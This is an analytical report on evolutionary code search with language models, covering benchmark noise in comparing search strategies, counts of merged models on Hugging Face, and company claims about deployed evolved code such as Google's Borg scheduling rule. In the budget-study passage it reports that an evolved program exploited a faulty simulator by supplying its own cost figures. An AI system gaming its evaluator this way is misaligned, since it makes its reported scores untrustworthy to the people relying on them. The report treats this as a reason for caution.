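Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for agent scaffolds and found that noise was the main problem. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS and independent sampling each searched for scaffolds using the 2024 questions, and the resulting scaffolds were then tested on the 2025 questions.

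All of the evolved scaffolds scored lower on the 2025 questions than a hand-written majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. Their accuracy dropped by more than 10% between the search and the test, compared with about 5% for majority voting. The newer questions may be harder, but that would affect both methods.

The likely cause is how the searches picked their winners. Each scaffold answered the 30 questions three times, and the error on such a score can be as large as 5 points, so the best of 50 scaffolds is likely to be a lucky one. When the team retested the winners ten times each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling 49% of the time. Independent sampling found a better scaffold once the team retested the most promising ones before choosing, and that scaffold did about as well as a ten-way majority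 vote.

### Why a single run misleads

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) measured how much the winning strategy depends on the budget. They compared OpenEvolve with two later strategies. EvoX also evolves its own selection rule, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it runs. The five tasks were packing circles, the Heilbronn problem and three computer systems problems: PRISM (scheduling requests to language models), Cloudcast (sending data cheaply between cloud regions) and ordering database transactions. Each strategy ran 40 times on each task for 200 iterations, using GPT-5 mini.

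If $f(x_{i,s})$ is the score of the program that run $i$ produced at iteration $s$, the best result from $k$ runs of $t$ iterations each is

$$\mathcal{B}_k(t) = \max_{1 \le i \le k}\; \max_{1 \le s \le t} f(x_{i,s}),$$

and the budget is $k \times t$ programs. The team calculated the average of this quantity over every way of choosing $k$ of the 40 runs. For $k = 1$ it is the score of an average run, and for $k = 40$ it is the score of the single best run. The table gives both for two tasks, with higher scores better.

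| Strategy | Cloudcast, one run | Cloudcast, best of 40 | Heilbronn, one run | Heilbronn, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, running each of the three strategies once would probably rank EvoX last, but with forty runs it comes first. Its runs vary a lot, so a typical one is poor but the best is excellent.

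However, EvoX's lead on Cloudcast in this example probably came from a faulty evaluator. A follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), reran the programs from what are apparently the same runs and found that EvoX's top program had exploited the simulator, which calculated costs from figures the program itself supplied. Without that program, EvoX and AdaEvolve were about level on the task. The Heilbronn evaluator does check its solutions, and AdaEvolve still leads there with one run and EvoX with 40, but EvoX's lead is below 1% and comes from the best of 40 runs.

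The budget study also bears on inheritance, because a budget can be used for longer lineages or for more fresh starts. With 800 programs on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22, although scores on that task barely differed. Across the tasks, Oved and colleagues could rank the strategies reliably only after using a large part of the full budget, and extra runs stabilized the ranking more steadily than extra iterations. Most papers report only one to three runs per method. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve and the tests of reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine also have too few runs.

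### Counting tokens instead of programs

The follow-up paper also compared the three strategies with independent sampling. Researchers normally let both methods generate the same number of programs. But a loop's prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, while an independent sample needs only the task description. In the team's logs, a loop used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, and independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. For the same money, sampling should therefore get nearly six times as many attempts.

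At equal numbers of tokens, the loops beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the advantage was 23 to 28%. Whether the comparison matched tokens or programs mattered less than the paper's title suggests, since the average advantage was 7% at equal tokens and 9% at equal numbers of programs. Discarding invalid programs made the largest single correction. One apparent fivefold advantage shrank to 2% when the team excluded a scheduler that had left out nearly all of its transactions.

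Oved and colleagues describe the loops' margins over independent sampling as lower bounds. They had only enough independent samples to match about a fifth of the loops' total spending. By that point, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while the loops were still getting better. The last doubling of samples added nothing on circle packing and 1.4% on Heilbronn.

A gap of a few percent can also decide whether a search sets a record. On circle packing, two of the three strategies beat independent sampling by 4%, while AlphaEvolve had improved on the previous record by less than 0.1%. In the Gideoni study, independent sampling came within 0.2% of ShinkaEvolve, but that study used Gemini 2.5 Pro and a different prompt. Oved and colleagues also found that the size of the strategies' advantage over sampling changed with the model.

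Results were also close on Smith's genetics problem. The OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve programs that Smith tested on unseen data scored 0.85 to 0.86, and the best of 197 independent samples scored 0.876. This comparison favors sampling, because Smith chose the best sample by its score on the same test and had far more samples than evolved programs to choose from. One CodeEvolve run with extra prompts reached 0.882, the highest score.

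### When inheritance does help

The clearest evidence for inheritance comes from tasks where the feedback contains facts that the model cannot already know. Yang and Shi preregistered 1,750 short runs on nine tasks. Seven tasks involved improving the instructions for a language model, and two involved improving a small Python function. In half of the design, each edit started from the best version so far, and in the other half, each edit started from the original version. Both halves got the same number of evaluations and the same kinds of feedback, such as four failed examples per round.

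Averaged over the seven main tasks, accuracy on unseen examples was 0.238 higher when each edit built on the last success than when each edit started over. One of the two additional tasks shows why. The model had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. The restarting version's instructions only ever contained the four names from the first round, and its accuracy was 0.317. The version with inheritance kept the names it had learned, so later rounds could show it new ones, and its accuracy reached 0.856. On the main tasks, giving the restarting version a summary of every failure in each round narrowed the gap to 0.157.

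Yang and Shi designed five of the tasks themselves, and they acknowledge that this set-up favours methods that accumulate rules. They tested only a single line of descent, so the result is not evidence about archives or islands. It does suggest that a loop should be worthwhile when the model has to learn from each round, as it does with a company's internal categories or rules. On many mathematical problems, the model already knows the useful techniques and learns little from a score.

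*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for evolution in writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 programs. The evolutionary variants kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first samples. Because the comparison counted programs, not tokens, prompting alone probably used fewer tokens. However, if it had already stopped improving, more samples may not have changed much.

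*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs, each 100 iterations long, of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, another evolutionary system. The best final program was typically only six steps of inheritance from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. The other iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier.

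Much of the later progress on mathematics also came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and let an ordinary optimiser tune their numerical constants, using only 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. On one Heilbronn run, evolution reached a score of 0.521 in 100 iterations and tuning reached 0.886. The early rounds still mattered, because they produced the programs that were tuned. But tuning might replace many of the later rounds, even on the problem where loops beat sampling by the most.

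### Real conflicts and differences of budget or task

The Gideoni and Oved studies mostly agree when compared on the same problem. In both, independent sampling does worse than the loops on circle packing and Heilbronn triangles, even though sampling looks strong in the Gideoni study as a whole and the loops look only slightly better in the Oved study. The size of the gap differs between the studies, and the model and the prompt are likely reasons.

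AlphaEvolve's ablation does not conflict with the baselines either, because its control kept restarting from the same program, much like the version that lost in Yang and Shi's tests. The ablation also covered the touching spheres in 11 dimensions. For $20, neither ShinkaEvolve nor the baselines got beyond 438 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593, so a test at that price cannot show which kind of search would reach 593. Complicated systems do not always have an advantage at larger budgets, though. Gideoni and colleagues cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

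The evidence conflicts most on scaffolds. Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA differ on the value of an archive, and independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve on the AIME questions. The tasks differ, since repairing software needs a much larger scaffold than calling a model ten times. Running the full and reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine several times each, with final scores on unseen tasks, would settle most of the question, although few groups could afford it at the original prices.

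## Counts of merged models in public repositories

Most developers who release a model's weights put them on Hugging Face, so it is a good place to start counting evolved models. The site had 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of Hugging Face's own report. That total should include most of the merged models that developers made by evolutionary search and shared, though they may not be labelled as merges.

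### What a model's page records about its parents

Each model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a text file that describes it and starts with a block of fields such as licence and language. One field, base_model, names the model's parent. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, a merge should list two or more parents there. The site then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantization, which stores the parent's weights less precisely to save memory. The uploader can override this.

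The result is a lineage record like the one Rana and Singh want regulators to ask for, except that it is voluntary. Uploaders fill it in by hand or let their software do it. According to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, Mergekit drafts a model card for each merge, which the user can edit. Hugging Face's staff sometimes propose a missing entry, as davanstrien did in *Add base_model metadata*, but they can hardly do this for millions of models.

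Some people may also have chosen not to label their merges, because visitors to the Open LLM Leaderboard could filter out the labelled ones. In *Add merge tag*, ThiloteE accused one uploader of "degrading the leaderboard" in this way. Users also disagreed about what counts as a merge, for example whether the word covers a model assembled from several others that sends each input to some of them.

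The documentation describes no field for how the maker of a merge chose its recipe, so a merge whose recipe CMA-ES found in a thousand trials has the same kind of record as one whose recipe a hobbyist guessed.

### Merges among 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and joined them into family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. They found merges "considerably more rare" than other relations between models, but gave no number. They left merges out of their main analysis because a model with two parents breaks the tree structure.

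They mainly studied how the recorded traits of models change from parent to child. In 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, the child had a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes were from the restrictive licences that companies such as Google and Meta write for their models to permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences fits 84% of the changes. Some of the new licences probably break the terms of the old ones. The list of supported languages also tends to shrink towards English alone. Model cards get shorter too, with a parent's card on average about twice as long as its child's. This may make evolved merges harder to trace, since the card is where a maker would mention the search.

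Laufer and colleagues call these changes drift. In genetics the word means random change, whereas here it means change in a consistent direction. They also found that two fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. To see why this is surprising, suppose each child has a chance $m$ of changing some tag. Parent and child then match with probability $1-m$. If every change goes to the same new value, two siblings match with probability

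$$(1-m)^2 + m^2,$$

because either both kept the old value or both adopted the new one. With $m = 0.8$, a parent and child match 20% of the time and siblings 68%. If the changes scattered evenly over ten new values, siblings would match only about 10% of the time. Siblings come out ahead only if more than half of the children change, and they change in the same direction.

Licences change far too rarely to produce this pattern on their own, at least if siblings change independently. Part of the effect may be an artefact of tagging. Every recorded fine-tune has a tag that names its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks, which would make them look more alike unless the team removed it. The team found the same pattern in the text of the model cards, but many uploaders use the same automatic templates, which could have a similar effect.

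Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drift reflects pressure from the market and from developers' habits. That seems plausible, but the drift isn't evidence of selection in Lewontin's sense, where models with certain traits have more descendants than others. Comparing parents with their children measures what people change when they copy a model. Uploaders who swap one licence for another are directing the variation, and the licences would drift in the same way if every model had the same number of children.

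### Why merges look common when one counts links

Merges can also look common in the same dataset. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used it to study how language models gain the ability to handle images. Among links that start from a text-generation model, Cebrian found 11,594 merge links and 22,928 fine-tuning links, or about one merge for every two fine-tunes.

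Counting links overstates the number of merges relative to fine-tunes, because a fine-tune normally has one parent and so one link, while a merge has a link for each parent. For example, ten fine-tunes would produce ten links, and so would five two-parent merges. The table converts Cebrian's link counts into model counts on the assumption that every merge has exactly two parents.

| Relation | Links | Share of links | Models | Share of models |
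|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 22,928 | 50.8% | 22,928 | 58.3% |
| Merge | 11,594 | 25.7% | 5,797 | 14.7% |
| Quantization | 10,487 | 23.2% | 10,487 | 26.7% |
| Adapter | 97 | 0.2% | 97 | 0.2% |

If merges had three parents on average, there would be only about 3,900. There could be more than 5,797 if some merges have only one parent that counts as a text-generation model, but never more than 11,594.

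Another reason Cebrian's findings differ from those of Laufer and colleagues is that Cebrian counted only text-generation parent models, while Laufer and colleagues described the whole site, including its image generators, speech recognisers and classifiers. Merging is mostly done by people who work with language models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found it about 35 times more common in language modelling than in computer vision.

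Cebrian's count also includes only 97 adapter links, which Cebrian calls too few for a stable estimate. A public table of the 20 organisations whose models have the most derivatives lists 94,320 adapters for Alibaba's Qwen models alone, more than all the other relations combined. If the count included all adapters, merges would be a much smaller share of the total.

Cebrian also found that only 12 of the 11,594 merge links, about 0.1%, led from a text model to one that handles images and text, compared with 0.2% of fine-tuning links. People therefore rarely use merging to give a text model a new kind of input, although Akiba and colleagues' vision-language experiment shows that merging can improve a model that already handles images.

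### How much the records miss

Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Many of the others have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but nobody knows how many. Estimates of how many models have a model card differ. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, whereas Horwitz and colleagues wrote that more than half had none. Having a card doesn't mean that a model is documented, since the shortest one Laufer and colleagues found has 11 characters.

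In the table of 20 organisations, the merge column is zero in every row, out of about 424,000 derivatives. This can't be right, because Cebrian found thousands of merge links on the same site. Whoever compiled the table probably failed to detect merges or counted them as other derivatives. The column for other derivatives contains 5,958 models, or 1.4% of the total. For Mistral, whose 7-billion-weight model was the ancestor of the parents that Akiba and colleagues merged, it contains 1,076, or 8% of the company's derivatives.

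The total number of links is also uncertain. Cebrian gives 3.02 million for the whole dataset. If 30% of the 1.86 million models name a parent, those models would have more than five links each on average, which is hard to believe when most derivatives have one parent. Many links may appear in the dataset twice, once under the parent and once under the derivative.

Sources disagree on how many models are derived from Qwen, a well-known model family. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from Hugging Face's August report. Also in August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). These figures measure different things, and counts of merged models would have the same problem.

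Automatic uploads also distort the counts. One person with a script like Labonne's Automerger could add many merges that nobody uses. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, but spam still produced a spike in June 2024.

### Merges as a share of downloads

Downloads are a closer measure of real use than the number of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Its sample is the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which comes to 2,875 distinct models and 49.6% of all downloads. The table gives the share of the sample's downloads that went to models made with each method. Trained annotators looked up how each model was made, so these shares depend less on what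 uploaders typed into a form.

| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Quantization | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar methods | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

Merging's share was highest in 2023, before Akiba and colleagues published their method and before mergekit offered evolutionary search, so people almost certainly chose the recipes for those merges by hand. If automated search had made merges much more attractive to users, the share should have risen after 2024, but it stayed roughly level. Evolved merges could still have replaced handmade ones within the 1.3%.

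The sample also leaves out the less popular models that account for half of all downloads, and merges by hobbyists may be more common among them. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models are often more popular than their parents. Descendants of merged models also got 30% more downloads on average than descendants of comparable unmerged ones, though the team notes that this doesn't show that merging caused the difference. People may choose to merge models that are already good. A fine-tuned or quantized version of an evolved merge is also partly a product of evolutionary search, but Hugging Face records it as a fine-tune or a quantization.

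Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated tests repeatedly fetch the same small models, while a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, as Lambert and Brand point out. Because downloads are concentrated, the merge share is sensitive to a few popular models, though less so than Hugging Face's March report suggests. The report attributes the 49.6% of downloads to 200 models, which looks like a misreading of the 2,875 in the sample.

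### An upper bound for evolved models

The share of public models that came from evolutionary merging is the product of two fractions,

$$\frac{E}{N} = \frac{M}{N} \times \frac{E}{M},$$

where $N$ is the number of public models, $M$ the number of merges, and $E$ the number of merges whose recipe came from an automated search.

Cebrian's links give a starting value for $M/N$ of 0.3%, or about 5,800 merges among 1.86 million models, assuming two links per merge. This count misses merges of models without a text-generation tag and merges that name no parents. The next table corrects for both with deliberately generous assumptions.

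| Assumption | Merged models | Share of public models |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded merges of text-generation models only | 5,800 | 0.3% |
| Merges of other models are as common, relative to fine-tunes | 48,000 | 2.6% |
| In addition, only 30% of merges name their parents | 161,000 | 8.7% |

The second row uses the 191,072 fine-tuning links that Laufer and colleagues counted across the site, about eight times as many as start from Cebrian's text-generation models, and scales up the merges by the same factor. The result is surely too high, because merging is much rarer outside language models. The third row assumes that merges are no better documented than the average model. This is probably too pessimistic, because the average includes models that have no parents, and mergekit drafts a model card for its users. The true figure is likely nearer 1% than 9%, but the records are too poor to be sure.

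No published count of $E/M$ has turned up, from either model cards or tags. The only safe assumption is that it is at most 1, the value if a search had produced every merge. Evolved merges are therefore at most roughly 9% of public models, and at most 1.3% of 2025 downloads in the sample of popular models. The real shares must be lower, because people were merging models by hand before the search tools existed and Automerger picked its parents at random. Mencattini and colleagues also thought the cost of searching had probably kept evolved merges off public leaderboards. This evidence isn't enough to estimate $E/M$.

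Reading a random sample of model cards for merged models would be a fairly easy way to estimate how many of the models were made with an automated search. If none of 300 cards mentioned one, the share of all merge cards that do would probably be below 1%. Some makers might not mention a search that they ran, so it would be more reliable for mergekit to write the search settings into the card and for Hugging Face to add a field for them.

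The bound covers only public merged models. Anyone who published an adapter evolved with GENOME, for instance, would probably label it as an adapter, not a merge. Horwitz and colleagues think that companies and research laboratories hold many more models in private, and Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of AI use and 95% of revenue. Outsiders can't inspect the lineage of those models, so for most of the AI in use the only evidence is what developers disclose.

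## Company reports of deployed results

Evolved software leaves less public evidence than merged models because most companies keep their code private, so outsiders have to rely on company announcements. Most of these concern AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system that repeatedly rewrites marked blocks of a program. Google has described one case in some detail, a short rule that helps assign jobs to machines in its data centres.

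### Google's data-centre scheduling rule

Borg, the software that manages Google's machines, receives a constant flow of jobs that each need processor capacity and memory. A machine that runs out of memory can take no more jobs, even if many of its processor cores are free. Engineers call such leftover capacity stranded resources. Assigning jobs to machines is like packing items into boxes in the warehouse example, except that each job has two sizes, its processor and memory needs, and Borg must place it without knowing which jobs will arrive next.

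Novikov and colleagues used Borg's existing rule for ranking machines as the starting program for an early version of AlphaEvolve. A data-centre simulator scored candidates on past snapshots of jobs and machines from across Google's fleet.

The search produced a function of seven lines. Suppose a job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory. The machine's score is

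$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, alongside some other objectives. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule penalises lopsided fits.

For example, a job might need 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 20 free cores and 10 free gigabytes, $c$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 0.8, which gives a score of about −9. Placing the job there would strand most of the remaining 18 cores, because only 2 gigabytes would be left for them. A machine with 4 free cores and 16 free gigabytes scores −3 and would still have room for another identical job. The standalone terms $c$ and $m$ favour machines with more free space, so a machine with 40 free cores and 160 free gigabytes would score −2.1, higher than both.

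The alternative was deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose a machine for each job. Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and engineers can read it. If Borg puts a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can calculate the scores by hand to see why. A neural network's choice would be harder to explain because it would depend on many weights that mean nothing individually.

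Before release, the team tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the rule then in production. A bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it, because Borg first finds the available machines that can run the job and the rule only ranks those. Google then installed the rule across the whole fleet. Measurements after the release agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Novikov and colleagues.

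In a fleet of a million identical machines, 0.7% of capacity would equal 7,000 machines. The 0.7% figure deserves more trust than most company claims about evolved code, because the team measured it on live machines as well as in a simulator. However, Novikov and colleagues give no margin of error and describe no comparison group of machines that kept the old rule. Changes in the mix of jobs over time could account for part of the difference.

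### Other uses inside Google

The next table lists the main results that Google has reported from its own systems and research. The 2025 entries come from the white paper, and the 2026 entries come from an update that Novikov and colleagues published that May. The last column is a judgement based on Google's wording, which is often unclear about whether the evolved code is live.

| Use | Reported | Result | Status |
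|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | 2025 | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | In production |
| Kernel for training Gemini | 2025 | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | In production |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU chip | 2025 | Unnecessary bits removed | Adopted in a chip design |
| FlashAttention kernel | 2025 | 32% faster | Research |
| Spanner compaction | 2026 | Write amplification down 20% | Apparently in production |
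| Cache replacement | 2026 | Two days of search replaced months of work | Unclear |
| Compiler strategies | 2026 | Storage footprint of software down nearly 9% | Unclear |
| Power-grid model | 2026 | Feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Research |
| Quantum circuits | 2026 | Errors ten times lower | Research |

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a particular kind of chip. The Gemini kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size, scoring each candidate rule by its running time on real chips. It changed only how the kernel divides the work, so it could not make the kernel compute wrong answers. The team collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of the sizes and tested the result on the other half.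 The two reported savings are consistent if this kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time before the change.

AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits in the source code of a circuit in TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns this code into a chip layout also detected the problem independently, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Their 2026 update quotes Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on a "counterintuitive" circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs. This may be a different circuit, since their white paper called the earlier change simple.

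Spanner, a Google database, periodically merges its stored files in a process called compaction, which rewrites data that users have not changed. Evolutionary search produced the rule that guides compaction. Write amplification is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount users asked to write. If Spanner used to write 10 gigabytes for every gigabyte requested, a 20% cut would bring this down to 8.

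The compiler result is harder to classify. According to the May 2026 update, AlphaEvolve provided "insights" for new compiler strategies that made software smaller. If engineers took an idea from an evolved program and wrote their own version, the deployed code is not descended from evolved code in the ordinary sense, although the search contributed to it.

For the power grid, the evolved component was part of a neural network that proposes how much each power station should generate. Kohli, a chief scientist at Google, says simulations have shown a benefit to grids.

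### The cloud service and its customers

Google announced in December 2025 that it was selling AlphaEvolve to outside companies in a private preview (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). On 9 July 2026 it opened the service to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). The service sends edited candidates to the customer, which scores them on its own computers and returns only the scores, so companies can use it without giving Google their test data.

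*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) has the fullest list of customers. It covers sixteen organisations, nine of which appear below.

| Organisation | Task | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM Logistic | Routes for collecting orders in a warehouse | 10.4% improvement | In production at one site |
| Klarna | Training a large machine-learning model | Throughput doubled | Unclear |
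| JetBrains | Speed of its programming software | Over 15–20% better | Unclear |
| Coolblue | Forecasting demand over 28 days | Error more than 5% lower | Unclear |
| WPP | Predicting how advertisements perform | 5–10% more accurate | Unclear |
| Schrödinger | Models for simulating molecules | About four times faster | Unclear |
| Kinaxis | Supply-chain forecasting | Accuracy measures over 22% better, runtime down over 90% | Early tests |
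| Infineon | Chip design | No figure | First experiments |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Scientific code for a supercomputer | Months of work cut to days | Research |

FM Logistic's project has the clearest status. It began as a pilot in Poland and is now in production, according to Google Cloud, and the company is considering other sites. The evolved algorithm can return orders to the common pool for a better-fitting route to collect later. In trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve 'global first'*, the company says that staff at the site now travel over 15,000 kilometres less each year. If that is 10.4% of the old distance, they used to travel about 145,000 kilometres a year. The saving is useful for one warehouse, but the algorithm is a tiny part of the world's logistics software.

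Klarna, a payments company, applied AlphaEvolve to one of its largest training pipelines, under rules that require exactly reproducible results. Unusually, it reports the size of its search, nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is furthest from deployment, because its code still has to pass rigorous testing and expert review before anyone adds it to scientific applications. Its researchers ran candidates on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the laboratory's Oscar Hernandez told MeriTalk how much time this saved (*Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*).

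### Reports from other companies

Meta has reported the most substantial deployment outside Google. Its advertising systems run many models on several kinds of chip, and each combination needs its own kernels, which are too numerous for specialists to tune by hand. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that writes and tests kernels automatically. The agent raised the throughput of one advertising model, Andromeda, by over 60% on Nvidia chips and sped up the training of another by over 25% on Meta's own chips.

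An earlier paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads. The range is probably wide largely because some of the original code had been tuned better than the rest. The system searches a graph of candidates, so it belongs in the narrow count if it builds new kernels from those that scored well, as such searches usually do. All its kernels gave correct results across 480 combinations of operation and hardware. That is closer to a total than any figure Google has published about its infrastructure, but it counts the combinations tested, and Meta does not report how many kernels it runs in total.

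Meta also has an agent that proposes and runs experiments on its advertising models. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) reports that the agent's first production rollout doubled average accuracy across six models. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the measure, because accuracy in the everyday sense cannot double if it starts above 50%. The agent improves on earlier results, and people approve its key decisions. It fits the broad count better because the report does not describe an archive from which the agent draws parents.

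Snowflake, a database company, offers customers an evolutionary tool. Its *Optimize Cortex AI Functions with CoCoEvolve* describes a loop in which a coding agent makes the edits and can look up earlier candidates and run trial queries before it commits to one. On hard data-analysis benchmark questions held out from the search, the loop raised one agent's score from 21.6% to 92.8%. Customers can use a lighter version, in public preview, to improve their own AI functions. This makes evolved prompts and code easy to produce, but Snowflake does not report how many customers have put them to use.

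Sakana AI has published many evolutionary methods but has reported less deployment. Its *ShinkaEvolve* covers research tasks such as circle packing and agents for mathematics competitions. Chip companies appear in these reports mainly as AlphaEvolve customers. No comparable report from OpenAI or Anthropic has turned up, although either company could be running such searches without announcing it.

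### Can anyone else confirm the figures?

Nobody outside these companies and their partners seems to have confirmed any of the deployment figures so far. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that every number in the July release came from Google or from a customer's testimonial on Google's blog, and that the announcement included no independent benchmarks or prices. A customer's statement is somewhat better evidence than the seller's, since the customer knows whether its warehouse runs faster. But Google staff worked on the FM Logistic project, and both companies benefit from reporting good results.

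Some figures also lost their qualifications as people repeated them. Kinaxis reported its gains from "early testing" on benchmark datasets, but InfoQ reported only that accuracy rose and runtime fell. InfoQ also put the 9% reduction in the storage footprint of software straight after the Spanner result, so readers could easily mistake it for a saving in Spanner's stored data. WPP's gain was 10% in the May update but 5–10%, depending on the use, in the July announcement.

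Novikov and colleagues printed the scheduling rule in full, so another operator of large data centres could test it on its own job records. However, the search tailored the rule to Google's workloads, so results elsewhere would neither confirm nor refute the 0.7% figure.

Academic work can show that gains of this kind are plausible. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) presents AI-driven searches on four published problems in computer systems, including using cheap but interruptible cloud machines without missing deadlines, and ordering database transactions. The paper does not check what any company has deployed. The budget studies by Oved and colleagues also give reason for caution about simulator results, because one of their top programs had exploited the simulator that scored it.

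### Why the reports give no fraction

The reports don't state what share of searches ended in released code, or what share of all deployed software came from such searches.

Google reported its failures on open problems in mathematics, but for its infrastructure it names successes without stating how many searches it started, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Klarna's 6,000 candidates don't provide a rate across projects either, because they all belong to one project. A company's announcement of 8 successful projects might look the same whether it tried 10 or 200.

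Novikov told VentureBeat in 2025 that the team looks for "critical pieces" whose improvement will have as much impact as possible, and for problems with clear evaluators. Gains on such code don't show how well the method works elsewhere. InfoQ quotes a commenter who points out that most production software is business logic without a clear measure of success. The method can't currently do much with business logic, so evolved code is probably a small share of production software. That share can't be calculated from a list of successes, because nobody has published the total amount of code.

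The 0.7% measures how much computing capacity the new rule saves compared with the old one, not the evolved share of Google's code or computing. If Google ran 100 million lines of code, a number invented for this example, the seven-line rule would make up 0.000007% of them. Yet Borg uses the rule to place jobs throughout the fleet, so evolved code affects nearly all of Google's computing. A better rule found next year might save only another 0.1%, and the share of evolved code would stay the same. The savings in the tables can't be added together, because one is a share of computing capacity, another of Gemini's training time and another of the data that Spanner writes.

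Google has also said that AI writes 75% of its new code. This figure counts AI-written code whether or not evolutionary search produced it. It includes a function that a coding assistant writes and an engineer accepts, although no programs competed and none descended from a high-scoring parent. AlphaEvolve's programs are written by AI too, so the evolved share of Google's new code can hardly exceed 75% by much, if at all, but a limit that high is of little use. The figure also leaves out the older code that still runs most systems.

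### What a company would have to log

A company could calculate both fractions if it kept a few records that it may already have in scattered form.

- Every search it starts, including those it abandons, with the number of candidates and whether scores decided which ones became parents.
- The outcome of each search: whether the best candidate beat the existing code, whether people rewrote it, and whether it went into use.
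- A tag on each deployed block of code that came from a search, kept up to date when engineers edit or remove the block.
- The size of all deployed code, and some measure of how much each part runs, such as processor time.

Let $w_b$ be the size of block $b$, and let $E$ be the set of blocks that came from an evolutionary search. Then

$$\text{evolved share} = \frac{\sum_{b \in E} w_b}{\sum_{b} w_b}.$$

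The same formula gives the share by use if $w_b$ is processor time instead of size. Suppose a company started 40 searches, of which 12 beat the existing code and 5 led to a release. Its success rate is 5/40, or 12.5%. If the 5 released blocks contain 200 lines out of 10 million and use 3% of all processor time, the evolved share is 0.002% by size and 3% by use. Processor time would still understate the importance of a rule like Borg's, which takes very little computing itself but controls how the rest is used.

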